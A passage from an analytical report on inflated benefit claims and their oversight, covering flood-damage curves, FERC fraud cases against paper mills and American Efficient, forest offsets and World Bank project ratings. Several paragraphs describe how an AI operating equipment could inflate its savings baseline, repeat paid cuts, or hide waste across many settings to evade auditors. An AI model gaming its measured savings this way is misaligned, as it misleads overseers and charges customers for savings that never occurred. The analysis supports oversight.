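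Comiskey, who worked for the Corps, described errors in both directions. The damage curves often date from the planning of a project, and many projects are about 50 years old, so the curves leave out everything people have built since. When the Louisville district updated its curves, its damage estimate for a 1977 flood in Frankfort, Kentucky, rose by about 270 percent. On the other hand, the method assumes that people would have built on the floodplain even without the dam, when some surely built there because of it. Counting every new building as saved property therefore estimates the losses if the dam vanished just before the storm, rather than what the country would have lost if nobody had built it.

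The Corps has been replacing the old curves with detailed models of each river basin. *Calculating Annual Flood Damages Reduced using the Corps Water Management System*, by Evans, a Corps engineer, compares the two methods for two reservoirs on the upper Susquehanna River in fiscal year 2020. The new model gave benefits 250 percent higher. Evans took this as evidence that the old method had undercounted, which is likely given the missing buildings. Changing the method can therefore more than triple the reported benefit without any change in how the dams perform.

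National totals have risen even faster. The National Research Council's *National Water Resources Challenges Facing the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2011) reports that Corps projects prevented an average of $22.3 billion of damage a year from 2000 to 2009. For 2012 to 2021, the Bureau of Reclamation and U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *State of the Infrastructure* (2024) reports an average of $169.9 billion, with $349 billion in fiscal year 2021 alone. The later report gives no method or margin of error for these totals. General inflation explains only a small part of the more than sevenfold rise. New models, wetter years and more building behind levees may each explain some of the rest, but a reader can't tell how much.

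The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had doubts about the programme long before that rise. In 2002 it rated the programme "Results Not Demonstrated", noting that outside reviews were not a regular part of the process and that the nation's actual flood damage was still increasing. Losses might have grown faster without the projects, so rising damage doesn't prove that they failed, and OMB attributed the increase partly to building on unprotected floodplains. OMB later asked the Corps to collect better evidence of what completed projects contributed, and the Corps replied that nobody had funded the work.

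Comiskey had proposed a modest version of that work. After a flood, a sample of about ten districts would compare the actual damage with the damage their curves predicted for that water level. Like replaying alarms that the fallback handled, this tests the model where the answer is known, but it can't test the curve at the higher level the river never reached. Updating the curves costs more, and the Baltimore district estimated that recalculating them for the Susquehanna basin would cost about $4 million.

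## How paid sellers of energy savings inflated their claims

American grid operators pay companies by the megawatt for using less electricity, whereas nobody pays the Corps of Engineers according to how much flood damage it prevents. Some of these companies were paid for reductions they had not caused. The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale electricity markets, has published orders against several of them. The orders draw on meter data, e-mails and sworn testimony, so they show in unusual detail how a company can fabricate a benefit claim. Some sellers inflated the baseline, and another took credit for savings that other people were already making.

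### The paper mills' baseline week

In 2007 New England's grid operator, ISO New England, paid large customers to draw less power from the grid on weekdays between 7 am and 6 pm. It measured the reduction by subtracting the customer's metered draw from a baseline. A new customer's baseline was its average draw at each hour over its first five business days. After that, the operator updated the average daily but skipped any day on which it had accepted the customer's offer to cut back, presumably so that real cutbacks would not lower the baseline.

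Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, used about 20 megawatts (MW) and generated some of it on site. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), on each of its five baseline days the mill turned its generator down by about 3 MW shortly before seven in the morning and bought the missing power from the grid until six in the evening. This cost about $10,000. Lincoln then ran the generator as usual and offered a reduction almost every weekday at $50 per megawatt-hour, the lowest price the rules allowed. Market prices were nearly always higher, so ISO New England accepted the offers, paid for the apparent reduction and left the baseline unchanged.

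A larger mill at Rumford, also in Maine, did the same on the advice of a consultancy, Competitive Energy Services. According to FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) against the consultancy, the mill cut its generation by 30 to 40 MW during the baseline days, at a cost of about $120,000. The consultancy's managing member, Richard Silkman, had told the mill it could earn this back within a week. ISO New England paid $36,193 for the first day and $3.3 million in just over six months.

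These invented figures show the method for a mill that always uses 100 MW:

| Period | Own generation | Draw from the grid | Baseline | Paid reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before joining | 90 | 10 | – | – |
| Baseline week | 60 | 40 | – | – |
| Every paid day afterwards | 90 | 10 | 40 | 30 |

*Megawatts, 7 am to 6 pm.*

On a paid day, the mill draws as much power from the grid as it did before it joined, but the grid operator pays it for a reduction of 30 MW over 11 hours, or 330 megawatt-hours. At $70 per megawatt-hour, that is $23,100 a day and about $3 million over 130 weekdays. If grid power costs $40 per megawatt-hour more than the mill's own, the baseline week costs the mill an extra $66,000, which three days of payments cover.

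The scheme depended on the daily low offers. If the operator rejected an offer, that day's draw of 10 MW would be included in the average. Each new day had a weight of 10 percent, so the baseline would fall from 40 MW to 37 MW after one rejected offer and to about 20 MW after ten. Lincoln went without an accepted offer on only seven days, mostly because it missed the deadline, yet its baseline fell by 1.7 MW over its time in the programme, more than half of what the generator cut had added.

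ISO New England even helped preserve Rumford's baseline. When the mill's generator failed in November 2007, the grid operator advised the consultancy to reset the baseline to its July level. The grid operator had the meter readings but did not know that Rumford had produced them by turning its generator down.

### What counts as normal?

Rumford settled with FERC in March 2013. That August, FERC fined Lincoln $5 million and Competitive Energy Services $7.5 million, and ordered them to return the $379,016 and $166,841 they had respectively received. Neither company disputed the generator cuts, but both denied fraud. They argued that no rule specified how to run a generator during baseline days and that ISO New England had called baseline methods complex. Lincoln added that its generator was unreliable, so a baseline without it was reasonable. It also argued that running the generator relieved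 the grid, and that the programme should reward this "pre-existing" reduction.

Competitive Energy Services asked what a "normal" baseline could mean for Rumford, whose purchases from the grid swung from hour to hour with fuel and power prices. The question is fair, and five days of measurements in July could not have answered it even if the mill had behaved honestly. But FERC did not need to know the right baseline to see that Rumford had inflated the measured one, because the mill had cut its generation only in the measured hours, although its own power was cheaper than grid power. FERC found no legitimate purpose for this and held that conduct can be fraudulent even if no specific rule forbids it.

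Lincoln did not pay, and FERC sued. The mill went bankrupt in 2015 while the case was pending. Under FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2016), Lincoln accepted the full penalty and admitted the facts, but neither admitted nor denied that they amounted to fraud. It was liquidating its assets and was unlikely to be able to pay in full. Silkman and his firm kept contesting their case, and a federal court rejected their argument that FERC had acted too late. FERC's *All Civil Penalty Actions 2020* records that the Silkman case also ended in a settlement, so the fraud findings are FERC's and not a court's.

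ISO New England's market monitoring unit had referred the case to FERC. The operator closed the loophole in February 2008 by tying the minimum offer to fuel prices, which raised it from $50 to $121. Offers then failed more often, and baselines could move back towards actual use. The operator said that redesigning the baseline itself might have taken more than a year.

### Fifteen cents for a refrigerator

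American Efficient, a company in Durham, North Carolina, did not need to alter a baseline. It sold savings in the *capacity market* of PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. A capacity market pays power plants for promising to be available in a future year. From 2009, PJM also let sellers offer energy efficiency in this market, reasoning that an efficient appliance reduces the number of power plants the grid needs.

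American Efficient bought sales data from retailers such as Home Depot, Lowe's and Walmart. It then calculated how much electricity the efficient products in the data should save and offered the total at auction, as INDY Week describes. In FERC's leading example, a customer buys a $10,619 refrigerator at Home Depot. American Efficient sends the store 15 cents and claims the rights to the refrigerator's energy savings. It has no contract with the customer, who doesn't know about the claim but helps pay for it through their electricity bill. American Efficient did this for more than a billion items and collected some $500 million from PJM over 11 years.

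The calculated savings may have been correct, but they did not show whether the seller caused them. PJM's rules required a product to do better than building codes and appliance standards, and an efficient refrigerator does use less power than a standard one. Suppose 1,000 customers buy a model that draws 10 watts less at peak times than the standard one, saving 10 kilowatts in total. If all of them would have bought it anyway, the payments to the shop saved nothing. If the payments led the shop to persuade 20 customers who would otherwise have bought the standard one, the payments saved 0.2 kilowatts.

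PJM's rulebook required a project "designed to achieve" a reduction, which FERC read as requiring additionality. Much of the evidence that American Efficient had failed this requirement came from its own staff. Its policy director at the time testified that it was "calculating what was already occurring", and another executive wrote in 2018 that "we do not need to provide additionality". American Efficient later argued that its payments raised retailers' profits and so encouraged them to promote efficient products. FERC replied that a company that believed this would have required retailers to spend the money on promotion, or at least checked whether sales rose, and American Efficient had done neither. The company also claimed savings from products sold before it had any agreement with the seller, so its payments could not have caused those sales. In some years these "historicals" made up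 about a third of what it sold in one of its markets.

On 15 April, FERC (2026) ordered American Efficient and its affiliates to pay a $722 million penalty and give up about $410 million in profits. The company denies wrongdoing. It says FERC misunderstood its contracts and measurement methods, and it dismissed the former policy director as a "disgruntled employee". Perhaps its best argument is that PJM had approved its participation more than 30 times. FERC answers that PJM did so without knowing the facts. American Efficient had not disclosed how small its payments were. It also had not told PJM that the grid operators in New England and the Midwest had disqualified it, and its managers worried that doing so would "poke the bear".

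American Efficient filed for bankruptcy on 18 July 2026, with liabilities of about $1.4 billion and assets of at most $10 million, according to Carolina Journal's *Durham energy firm files bankruptcy after $1.1B FERC fraud order*. If a penalty goes unpaid for 60 days, the law requires FERC to sue in a federal district court, where a judge would consider the facts afresh. The newspaper found no such suit in FERC's public records as of 22 July. In its own pending case, the company argues that FERC's procedure denied it a jury. In November 2025 a judge refused to halt FERC's proceeding on that ground, partly because a court would have to review any penalty before FERC could enforce it, according to Steptoe's *District Court Rules That FERC Enforcement Proceedings Do Not Violate the Constitutional*.

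### A saving the forecast already contained

PJM has since removed energy efficiency from its capacity auctions because it was counting the same savings twice, which would have happened even if every seller were honest. PJM forecasts demand to decide how much capacity to buy. Its forecasts used to take about four years to reflect new efficient equipment, and letting efficiency compete with power plants at auction corrected for that delay. In 2016 PJM adopted a forecasting model that included expected efficiency gains from the start, so PJM was counting them again when it bought efficiency at auction.

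The D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that reviewed the change, illustrated the problem with a simple example. Demand would be 120 MW, but efficiency gains reduce it by 20 MW, so PJM forecasts 100 MW. If PJM then buys 20 of those 100 MW from efficiency sellers, it has only 80 MW of real capacity to meet 100 MW of demand. PJM had avoided this shortage with an "addback", which increased its purchases by the amount efficiency sellers had sold. In the example, it would buy 100 MW of real capacity and 20 MW of efficiency. Customers then had enough power, but they paid for 120 MW when they needed 100. Efficiency payments for the 2025/26 delivery year alone came to $144 million.

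FERC approved the removal in its *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2024). American Efficient's subsidiary Affirmed Energy challenged the order, arguing that FERC had accepted PJM's forecasting model uncritically and ignored the benefits of efficiency, according to Troutman Energy Report's *DC Circuit Upholds PJM's Sunset of EER Participation in Capacity Auctions* (2026). The company also argued that the change was retroactive, because a project that won a place in one auction could previously enter up to three more. The DC Circuit rejected these arguments on 10 February 2026, with one judge dissenting in part. It did not decide whether any company's savings were real. In July Affirmed Energy asked the Supreme Court for more time to appeal, saying in its *Application for Extension of Time to File Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026) that it had invested about $50 million in reliance on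 the old rule.

More broadly, the industry objects that ending the payments will reduce savings, because they give companies a reason to promote efficient products. FERC accepted that incentives might weaken but judged that other considerations outweighed this. The objection would be stronger with evidence of how many sales the payments had caused. If PJM's forecast is accurate, it already accounts for the efficient refrigerators that people will buy anyway, so only extra sales could justify the payments.

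An AI operator's savings can end up in a forecast in the same way. If a utility plans next year's fuel budget assuming the AI will keep running, the budget already includes the AI's benefit, and a bonus for meeting the budget would pay for that benefit again.

### Forests that nobody was going to cut

Carbon offsets for protecting forests rest on a similar estimate. A developer predicts how much forest would disappear without its project (the baseline), measures how much does disappear, and sells credits for the difference. *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023) re-estimated the baselines of 26 project sites in six countries using synthetic control, which builds a baseline from a blend of similar unprotected areas. Most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with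 enough data, only about 6 percent of the credits that developers had expected to generate by 2020 corresponded to real reductions.

Developers and Verra, the organisation that certifies many of these credits, replied that such blends can miss local threats. A forest beside a planned road may be in more danger than its past losses suggest. Mitchard and colleagues (2023), in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, argued that West's team had used unsuitable deforestation data, matched the sites poorly and made calculation errors. Mitchard co-founded a company that maps forests for carbon projects, but the criticism of the data still deserves an answer. The dispute makes the 6 percent less certain but gives little support to the original baselines, which the sellers had predicted themselves under rules that left them a lot of choice. Verra has since adopted a method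 that bases the baseline on regional data, so developers no longer set it themselves.

### An operator that helps to write its own baseline

These claims lasted partly because the cost was spread over so many people that each had little reason to check them. ISO New England spread the cost of paying the mills across all its customers. PJM's payments to American Efficient work out to about 70 cents a year for each of the 67 million people it serves. If a regulator lets a utility recover an AI's performance bonus through electricity rates, customers will have just as little reason to check the AI's claims.

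An AI operator also resembles the mills, because it can control the equipment while someone is recording the baseline. Many deployers first run an AI as an adviser. Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 megawatt-hours a week under its usual staff. For two months the AI recommends colder water than the building needs, the staff comply, and use rises to 110. If the deployer uses those months as the baseline and then gives the AI full control, the AI can bring use back to 100 and appear to save 9 percent. Adjusting for weather would not correct this, because the weather did not cause the increase. DeepMind did not date its baseline, so this could in principle have happened there, though nothing suggests that it did.

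Updating the baseline each year can instead reward an AI for undoing its savings and repeating them. If a contract pays for savings against the previous year, an AI that cuts use from 100 to 90 and keeps it there is paid once. If it lets use return to 100 every other year, it can be paid for the same cut repeatedly, unless the contract also charges for increases.

The mills' scheme was easy to recognise once someone looked, because the records clearly show when a generator's output drops by 3 MW just before seven and recovers at six. An AI that adjusts hundreds of settings could spread the same effect across them so that no single change looked odd. As with the costs an AI might shift in a switchback, this could happen without anyone planning it, because an AI trained on its measured savings could learn to waste energy while its baseline is being recorded.

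That would leave an overseer with a weaker case than FERC had. FERC's rule against market manipulation requires proof of intent, and FERC had evidence of what people intended. Silkman had emailed Rumford about the cost of the baseline week, and Lincoln had asked the company that enrolled it to confirm that accepted offers would freeze its baseline. If an AI had learned the same trick from its training data, customers could pay for savings that never occurred, and investigators might find nobody who had meant to deceive those customers.

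## How development agencies rate their own projects

World Bank staff have less to gain from an inflated claim than the Maine paper mills did. The bank lends to governments for roads, schools and power lines, and it doesn't pay staff according to the benefits they report. But a failed project can hurt a team's reputation, and the team makes the first assessment of its own results, which is called a *self-evaluation*. The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which reports to the bank's board instead of its managers, then reviews that assessment. Thousands of projects now have ratings from both the team and the IEG. These ratings show how often the two disagree, though the reasons are harder to establish.

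### From completion report to "disconnect"

Suppose the bank finances an irrigation project whose stated objective is to raise a district's crop yields by 20 percent. The borrowing government collects the data while a bank team supervises. When the loan closes, the team produces a completion report and rates the outcome on a six-point scale from highly unsatisfactory to highly satisfactory. The rating should reflect how far the project achieved its objectives and how efficiently. The top three grades count as success. A report costs about $35,000, and outside consultants write many of them, according to the Independent Evaluation Group's *Report on Self-Evaluation Systems (ROSES 2016)* (2015).

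The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reviews every completion report and finished 307 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. An IEG reviewer reads the report, interviews the project's last team leader and assigns a separate rating. The bank calls it a "downgrade" when the reviewer's rating is lower than the team's, and it calls the gap between the two sets of ratings the "disconnect".

The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) downgraded 34 percent of projects in fiscal years 2012 to 2014. *Strategic Evaluations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao 2025) found that IEG lowered the ratings of nearly 30 percent of projects evaluated between 2007 and 2020 and raised fewer than 3 percent. If IEG and the Bank's project staff disagreed only by chance, upgrades would be about as common as downgrades.

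Project ratings by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) have improved since 2013. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2020* (2020) reports that the share of projects it considered successful fell from 71 percent in 2009 to 63 percent in 2013, then recovered to 79 percent in 2019. IEG's *Results and Performance of the World Bank Group 2024* (2024) reports that the average rating on the six-point scale rose from 3.8 in 2013 to 4.3 in 2020 and was still 4.3 in 2023.

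### Failed or unproven?

The disconnect is an uncertain measure of how much teams exaggerate. *Behind the Mirror* (2016), the Independent Evaluation Group's study of the whole self-evaluation system, reviewed a random sample of 105 downgrades and found that weak or missing evidence had contributed to 70 percent of them. A low rating can therefore mean either that a project failed or that nobody could show it had succeeded.

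Suppose teams call 100 projects successful and 80 of them really were. Reviewers downgrade 15 of the successes because nobody collected the data, and 10 of the 20 failures because the data show that they failed. The disconnect is 25 percent, although the teams were wrong about only 20 projects. The reviewers' total of 75 successes is closer to the truth than the teams' 100, but the reviewers misjudged 25 projects, the 15 successes they downgraded and the 10 failures they did not.

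An overseer may still prefer the reviewers' rule, since it puts the burden of proof on the claimant. But under that rule, better record-keeping can raise ratings. The share of projects with good monitoring rose from 31 percent in 2009 to 51 percent in 2019, so some of the improvement in IEG's ratings may reflect better evidence instead of better projects.

Even a perfectly accurate rating would not measure a project's effect, because it compares the result with a target and not with a counterfactual. These invented figures for the irrigation project show how different the answers can be:

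| Weather | Change on project farms | Change on similar farms nearby | Target | Target met? | Effect of the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good rains | +25 | +25 | +20 | Yes | 0 |
| Drought | −5 | −20 | +20 | No | +15 |

*Crop yields in percent; effects in percentage points.*

Project staff have reason to complain when a drought lowers their project's rating, but little reason to complain when good rains raise it. *Self-Evaluation and Learning*, a 2016 study led by Heltberg, suggested making the rating system fairer by allowing for disasters, conflicts and economic crises.

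Completion reports should credit a project only with results it caused, but the Independent Evaluation Group found that most did not try to rule out other explanations. Among reports that covered projects closed in 2012 and included some evidence on outcomes, 58 percent relied on a before-and-after comparison with no control group. The bank also runs impact evaluations that estimate a counterfactual, but these are voluntary and cover a minority of projects.

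Rating projects against their targets could also encourage teams to choose easy ones. A school project that promises only to increase enrolment can be rated a success without any evidence that pupils learned more. But the Independent Evaluation Group found in 2020 that projects with more ambitious objectives received only slightly lower ratings. The difference was not significant after it accounted for the type of loan and the quality of monitoring, so teams may gain little by choosing easy targets.

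### Checking from a desk

A reviewer who relies on the team's documents can notice a missing baseline or mismatched figures much more easily than a false crop yield that fits the rest of the report. In 2016 the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) reported that nobody systematically checked the quality of projects' monitoring data, and that auditing the data was outside the scope of its own reviews. Staff gave several examples of inaccurate data. At the time, IEG considered monitoring good in only about 30 percent of projects and excellent in 3 percent. In 2024 it reported that monitoring and evaluation were still inadequate in more than a third of projects.

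IEG also sent evaluators to visit some project sites and interview officials and beneficiaries. Qian and colleagues found that these field evaluations lowered the team's rating 49 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for desk reviews. IEG chose where to go partly because a rating was likely to be disputed, so the visited projects may have been more overrated than the others. The difference therefore doesn't prove that desk reviewers miss nearly half of the overrated projects. Visits to a random sample of projects would have given a much better estimate of what desk reviews miss.

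The Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) instead ended these evaluations in 2026, after their coverage fell from 14 percent of projects in fiscal year 2022 to 3 percent in 2025, according to its *FY27 Work Program and Budget and FY28-29 Indicative Plan*. It replaced them with "cluster evaluations", which use field visits to study why a group of similar projects worked or didn't. The bank may learn more per trip this way, but cluster evaluations aren't meant to check a particular team's rating.

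IEG and the bank's managers have also designed a shorter report for launch in 2026, in which software fills in some sections from existing project documents. IEG has begun to pilot AI in its reviews too. These changes should save time, and an AI might find inconsistencies that a hurried reviewer would miss. But if the AI reads only the project's own documents, it will have the same difficulty as a human reviewer in detecting a false crop yield.

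### When managers track the gap

The 2016 study drew on interviews with 110 managers and staff, many of whom feared the consequences of a bad rating. Some teams selected evidence and chose their words to defend a rating against IEG, a practice people at the bank called "gaming the system". One staff member said team leaders were "not fully candid, for fear that IEG will pick up on something".

Managers also watched the disconnect between teams' ratings and reviewers', and sometimes advised a team to propose a lower rating than it believed the project deserved. This reduces the disconnect without improving anyone's knowledge of the project, and it hides the team's real opinion, which may reflect information the reviewer lacks. Similarly, if a regulator fined a utility whenever its estimate of an AI's savings differed from a verifier's, the utility would have an incentive to report its guess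 at the verifier's figure instead of its own estimate.

Reviews probably do restrain teams, despite these side effects. Staff reported that 92 percent of the bank's research and advisory work had satisfactorily achieved its objectives, but the Independent Evaluation Group (IEG) didn't validate those ratings. IEG considered some of them unrealistically high, though advisory work may also have easier objectives than building a railway. Some staff thought the ratings of lending projects were too harsh, and one country manager called the bank "too conservative with its own assessment". IEG had an interest in the dispute because it had helped to design and run the system, and it accepted a share of the blame.

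Heltberg advised managers to pay less attention to ratings and the disconnect, and more to what staff learned. The bank has since moved towards reporting outcomes through a corporate scorecard of 22 indicators, which it is now reviewing. *World Bank Scorecard midterm review* (2026), from the Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the bank, criticises gaps in the methodology and an unclear timetable.

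### Moving the pass mark

The disconnect can depend heavily on how success is defined, as the African Development Bank's figures show. Its staff scored projects from 1 to 4 on relevance, effectiveness, efficiency and sustainability, and an average of 2.5 was enough for a satisfactory rating. A project could reach that average with 3 for relevance and sustainability and only 2 for effectiveness and efficiency.

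IDEV, the African Development Bank's independent evaluation unit, tested a stricter pass mark on 137 completion reports in its *Evaluation of the AfDB's Self-Evaluation Systems and Processes* (2020). IDEV also reviews the reports.

| Pass mark | Satisfactory according to staff | Disconnect with IDEV |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 97% | 15% |
| 3 | 80% | 39% |

The disconnect more than doubled at the higher pass mark, although the reports and reviewers were the same. A reviewer who lowers a score from 3.1 to 2.7 turns a pass into a fail at the higher mark but not at the lower one. An overseer would need to know two agencies' pass marks before deciding which was more honest.

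IDEV found a lack of candour, which it attributed partly to staff treating a project's rating as a judgment of themselves. Staff replied that desk reviewers ignored conditions in the field. Staff may well have known things that the reviewers didn't, but a board can't check knowledge that nobody has recorded. IDEV also found that the bank's annual results report had used staff ratings in recent years, mainly because the reviewed ratings arrived too late, so the report's readers got little benefit from the reviews.

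### Returns expected and returns estimated later

The World Bank estimates a project's economic rate of return at approval and again at closing, treating the project's costs as an investment and its benefits to society as the yield. Comparing the two estimates for more than 2,800 projects appraised between 1960 and 2019 suggests that about 60 percent were prone to optimism. Those projects were also 17 to 20 percent less likely to receive a satisfactory rating. This may be partly because efficiency counts towards the rating, and a disappointing return suggests low efficiency.

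Forecasts that were imprecise but unbiased would be too high about half the time, so 60 percent is a smaller excess than it may seem. The way a bank chooses projects can produce an excess even if its forecasters are unbiased. Suppose two projects would each return 10 percent, but forecasters expect 14 percent from one and 6 percent from the other, so their errors cancel out. If the bank funds only the project with the higher forecast, it will get 4 percentage points less than forecast. This is regression to the mean, as with the city that retimed its worst junctions.

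The estimate made when the loan closes is still largely a forecast, because a new road may last for decades and most of its benefits lie in the future. Both estimates also require a guess about what traffic and travel times would be without the road. If that guess was wrong in the same way both times, the two estimates could agree and both be far from the true return.

### Kinder ratings for a rival's founders?

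Political pressure could bias a rating even if the team had no wish to exaggerate. The China-led Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) opened in January 2016 with 57 founding members, many of them World Bank borrowers. In the AIIB's first three years, those borrowers took on over 20 percent fewer new World Bank infrastructure projects a year. Qian and colleagues suspected that the World Bank would try to keep them as customers by rating their projects generously, since other countries would hardly notice.

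A difference-in-differences analysis covered 3,192 projects in 138 countries, 26 of them founding members of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. After 2016, teams' ratings of founders' projects rose by 0.11 to 0.12 points more on the six-point scale than their ratings of other projects. This effect was small and significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. Founders' projects were also about 4 percentage points more likely to count as successful, but this difference was significant at the 10 percent level in only one of three versions of the analysis.

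The evidence is stronger for projects funded by the International Development Association, the part of the bank that lends to poorer countries on easy terms. The founders gained 0.19 to 0.23 points on these projects, while other loans showed no clear effect. The association's formula allocates money partly by how well a country's projects perform, so these borrowers benefit more from a better rating.

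Founders' projects might simply have improved. If their teams had instead inflated the ratings, a strict IEG would have downgraded them more often than other projects. In desk reviews, IEG was about as likely to downgrade founders' projects as others. In the 348 field evaluations, founders' projects were 37 to 39 percentage points less likely to lose any part of their rating.

Qian and colleagues conclude that political considerations probably influenced IEG too. But IEG would also have had less reason to downgrade projects that had really improved and that their teams had rated accurately. Comparing ratings can't show which explanation is right, because both raters could be biased or both could be right. Telling them apart would require a measure that neither rater controls, such as crop yields from satellite images. IEG also chose the projects for field evaluation, so those 348 may not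 be typical.

The researchers interviewed three economists who work or used to work at the bank. Two found political influence plausible, while the third knew of no case where it had affected a completion report. Earlier research gives the first two some support. Qian and colleagues recount that Kilby and Michaelowa found IEG's field evaluations were more favourable for countries with temporary seats on the United Nations Security Council. Malik and Stone found that ratings were more likely to be inflated when a Fortune 500 company was a contractor.

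### The Millennium Villages

The people who ran the Millennium Villages Project hoped to show that their approach could end extreme poverty, and outsiders could check some of the project's claims against public data. Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who then directed Columbia University's Earth Institute, led the project. From 2005 it gave groups of villages in ten African countries a combination of fertiliser, clinics, mosquito nets, schools and wells. It aimed to reach the United Nations' Millennium Development Goals for poverty, health and education by 2015.

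In 2010 the project published results from its first three years, mostly comparing the villages before and after. Michael Clemens and Gabriel Demombynes, economists at the Center for Global Development and the World Bank, responded with *When Does Rigorous Impact Evaluation Make a Difference?* They used national household surveys to examine changes around the sites in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria. Many of the same improvements had occurred there without the project. For example, mobile phones had spread quickly both in the Kenyan villages and across the rest of Kenya.

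This did not show that the project had failed. Governments and charities were also handing out mosquito nets in the surrounding areas, so people there were receiving ordinary aid rather than none. For a donor deciding whether to pay for the full package, ordinary aid is probably the more useful counterfactual.

In May 2012 the project's researchers wrote in *The Lancet*, a medical journal, that deaths among children under five were falling by 7.8 percent a year in the villages, three times as fast as the 2.6 percent in rural areas nationally. Clemens, Demombynes and two colleagues pointed out in a letter to the journal that the project had miscalculated the villages' rate and that its national figure came largely from earlier years, when child deaths were falling more slowly. On corrected figures, child deaths had fallen no faster in the villages than in their countries as a whole. The project's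 researchers acknowledged the error and withdrew the claim that progress had been three times as fast. Peer reviewers had missed the problem, but outsiders could find it because the national survey data were public.

The final evaluation, by Shira Mitchell, Andrew Gelman and colleagues, appeared in *The Lancet Global Health* in 2018. Sachs was a co-author. The researchers chose comparison villages that resembled the project's as closely as possible, then used 2015 surveys of both groups to compare 40 outcomes. The project villages did significantly better on 30 of them, with the largest gains in farming and health. The project had no significant effect on poverty measured by household consumption, although families in its villages owned more assets.

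The comparison with other villages suggests that the project improved many people's lives, although it met only about a third of its targets and a reviewer judging it by those targets might have called it a failure. However, the researchers selected the other villages after the fact and had no matching survey from before the project began, so some of the differences they found in 2015 may already have existed in 2005.

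## Public agencies and the difference an outside evaluator makes

The Millennium Villages at least published figures that outsiders could test. Many government projects have no such figures because nobody has tried to produce them. According to the National Audit Office's *Evaluating government spending* (2021), the British government had robust evaluation plans for only 9 of its 108 most complex and important projects in 2019, representing 8 percent of the £432 billion total. Another 77 projects, with 64 percent of the spending, had no evaluation arrangements.

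The National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, also surveyed the chief analysts of 16 departments. Seven said a lack of demand from senior policy colleagues was a barrier to using evaluation evidence. Six could publish findings promptly in only some cases or a limited number of cases. Departments sometimes struggled to get senior officials' approval to publish, so published evaluations may not be a fair sample of those carried out.

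The government created an Evaluation Task Force in 2021 to improve how its work is evaluated. The Task Force's *Government Major Projects Evaluation Review* (2025) found that 34 percent of 227 major projects had robust evaluation plans, and only 17 percent had a robust plan for judging whether the benefits were worth the cost. Robust evaluation plans were most common in infrastructure and construction (68 percent of projects) and least common in the military (2 percent). Some of these projects are at an early stage, and a good plan doesn't guarantee that anyone will carry it out. The Task Force was also assessing progress on its own mission, but the low ratings make it unlikely that it inflated the results.

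Project teams must now publish their business cases, including evaluation plans, and log every evaluation in a public registry, according to the *Progress report on the Government Major Projects Evaluation Review Action Plan* (2026). By then the portfolio had grown to £996 billion. The report gives no new count of robust evaluation plans, and the next full review is due by March 2028.

### Savings that nobody watched being measured

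American federal agencies do measure the results of energy savings performance contracts, but they leave most of the measuring to the seller. Under these contracts, a company pays for new equipment in a government building and guarantees a saving, and the agency repays the company out of the lower bills for up to 25 years. Each year the company calculates how much the agency has saved, so it estimates the benefit of its own work, as the Army Corps does with its flood figures.

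Companies working under the Energy Department's main contract reported 106 percent of the cost savings they had guaranteed, across six years of reports. But the Federal Energy Management Program's *Reported Energy and Cost Savings From the ESPC Program* (2024) notes that such annual summaries are based on the companies' own reports. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reports for 20 projects. GAO's *Energy Savings Performance Contracts* (2015) found that the reports for 14 of those projects included savings that had not occurred.

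The agencies themselves usually caused the overstatements. The Army closed part of a base, and the contractor reported what its equipment there would have saved if the buildings had stayed open. The Air Force removed equipment from a sewer upgrade, but the reported savings still included about $104,000 a year for it, some 40 percent of the project's total. The contracts allow this, and it is a fair way to divide risk, since the contractor shouldn't lose money because the Army moved out. But an overseer would be wrong to read the reported figure as the amount actually saved. GAO chose the 20 projects for their variety, so its findings can't be generalized to all such contracts. Some equipment also saved more than expected, and GAO didn't calculate the net error.

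Under federal guidance, agencies should send someone to watch the measurements. In 7 of the 20 projects, nobody from the agency watched any of them, and in 4 more they watched only some. Sending a witness may also add little. The GSA Office of Inspector General's *PBS Should Improve Its Oversight of the Energy Savings Performance Contract* (2025) examined a contract for ten federal buildings in Texas and Louisiana, under which government staff had to witness the baseline readings for new lighting. At the six Louisiana buildings, staff escorted the contractor and signed the forms, but three employees, who had signed for five of those buildings, said they had not reviewed the meter readings. At the Texas buildings, no government employee witnessed the measurements. The agency also let employees of maintenance contractors sign as government witnesses. It then negotiated the guaranteed savings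 using the contractor's baseline readings, which cannot be repeated once the old lights are removed.

Accurate meters don't make a savings claim reliable if the contract counts the wrong thing, as a wind farm at Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, shows. Siemens built five turbines there, and they generated about as much electricity as planned. The contract counted all power delivered to the plant's meter as a saving, whether or not the plant used it. Siemens had projected that the plant would use 92 percent of the power. But the turbines fed only one of the plant's two substations, and in the year to June 2016 the plant used 39.5 percent. It sold the rest at wholesale prices, sometimes at a loss, while buying power for the other substation at retail prices.

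The government paid $21.2 million over ten years for guaranteed savings it could not verify, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Additional Actions Would Help the National Nuclear Security Administration Realize Guaranteed Savings* (2026). A technical memorandum had described the problem in 2016, but the plant didn't connect the second substation until July 2025.

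### Four ways to meet a target

Public agencies seldom earn money for each unit of reported benefit, but their managers can lose their jobs over poor results. In the early 2000s the British government gave each English hospital trust between zero and three stars, based largely on a few key targets such as waiting times. The government publicly named trusts with no stars as failing, and their chief executives risked dismissal. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, argued that this system relied on the assumptions that the measured part of a service could stand for the whole and that gaming didn't matter.

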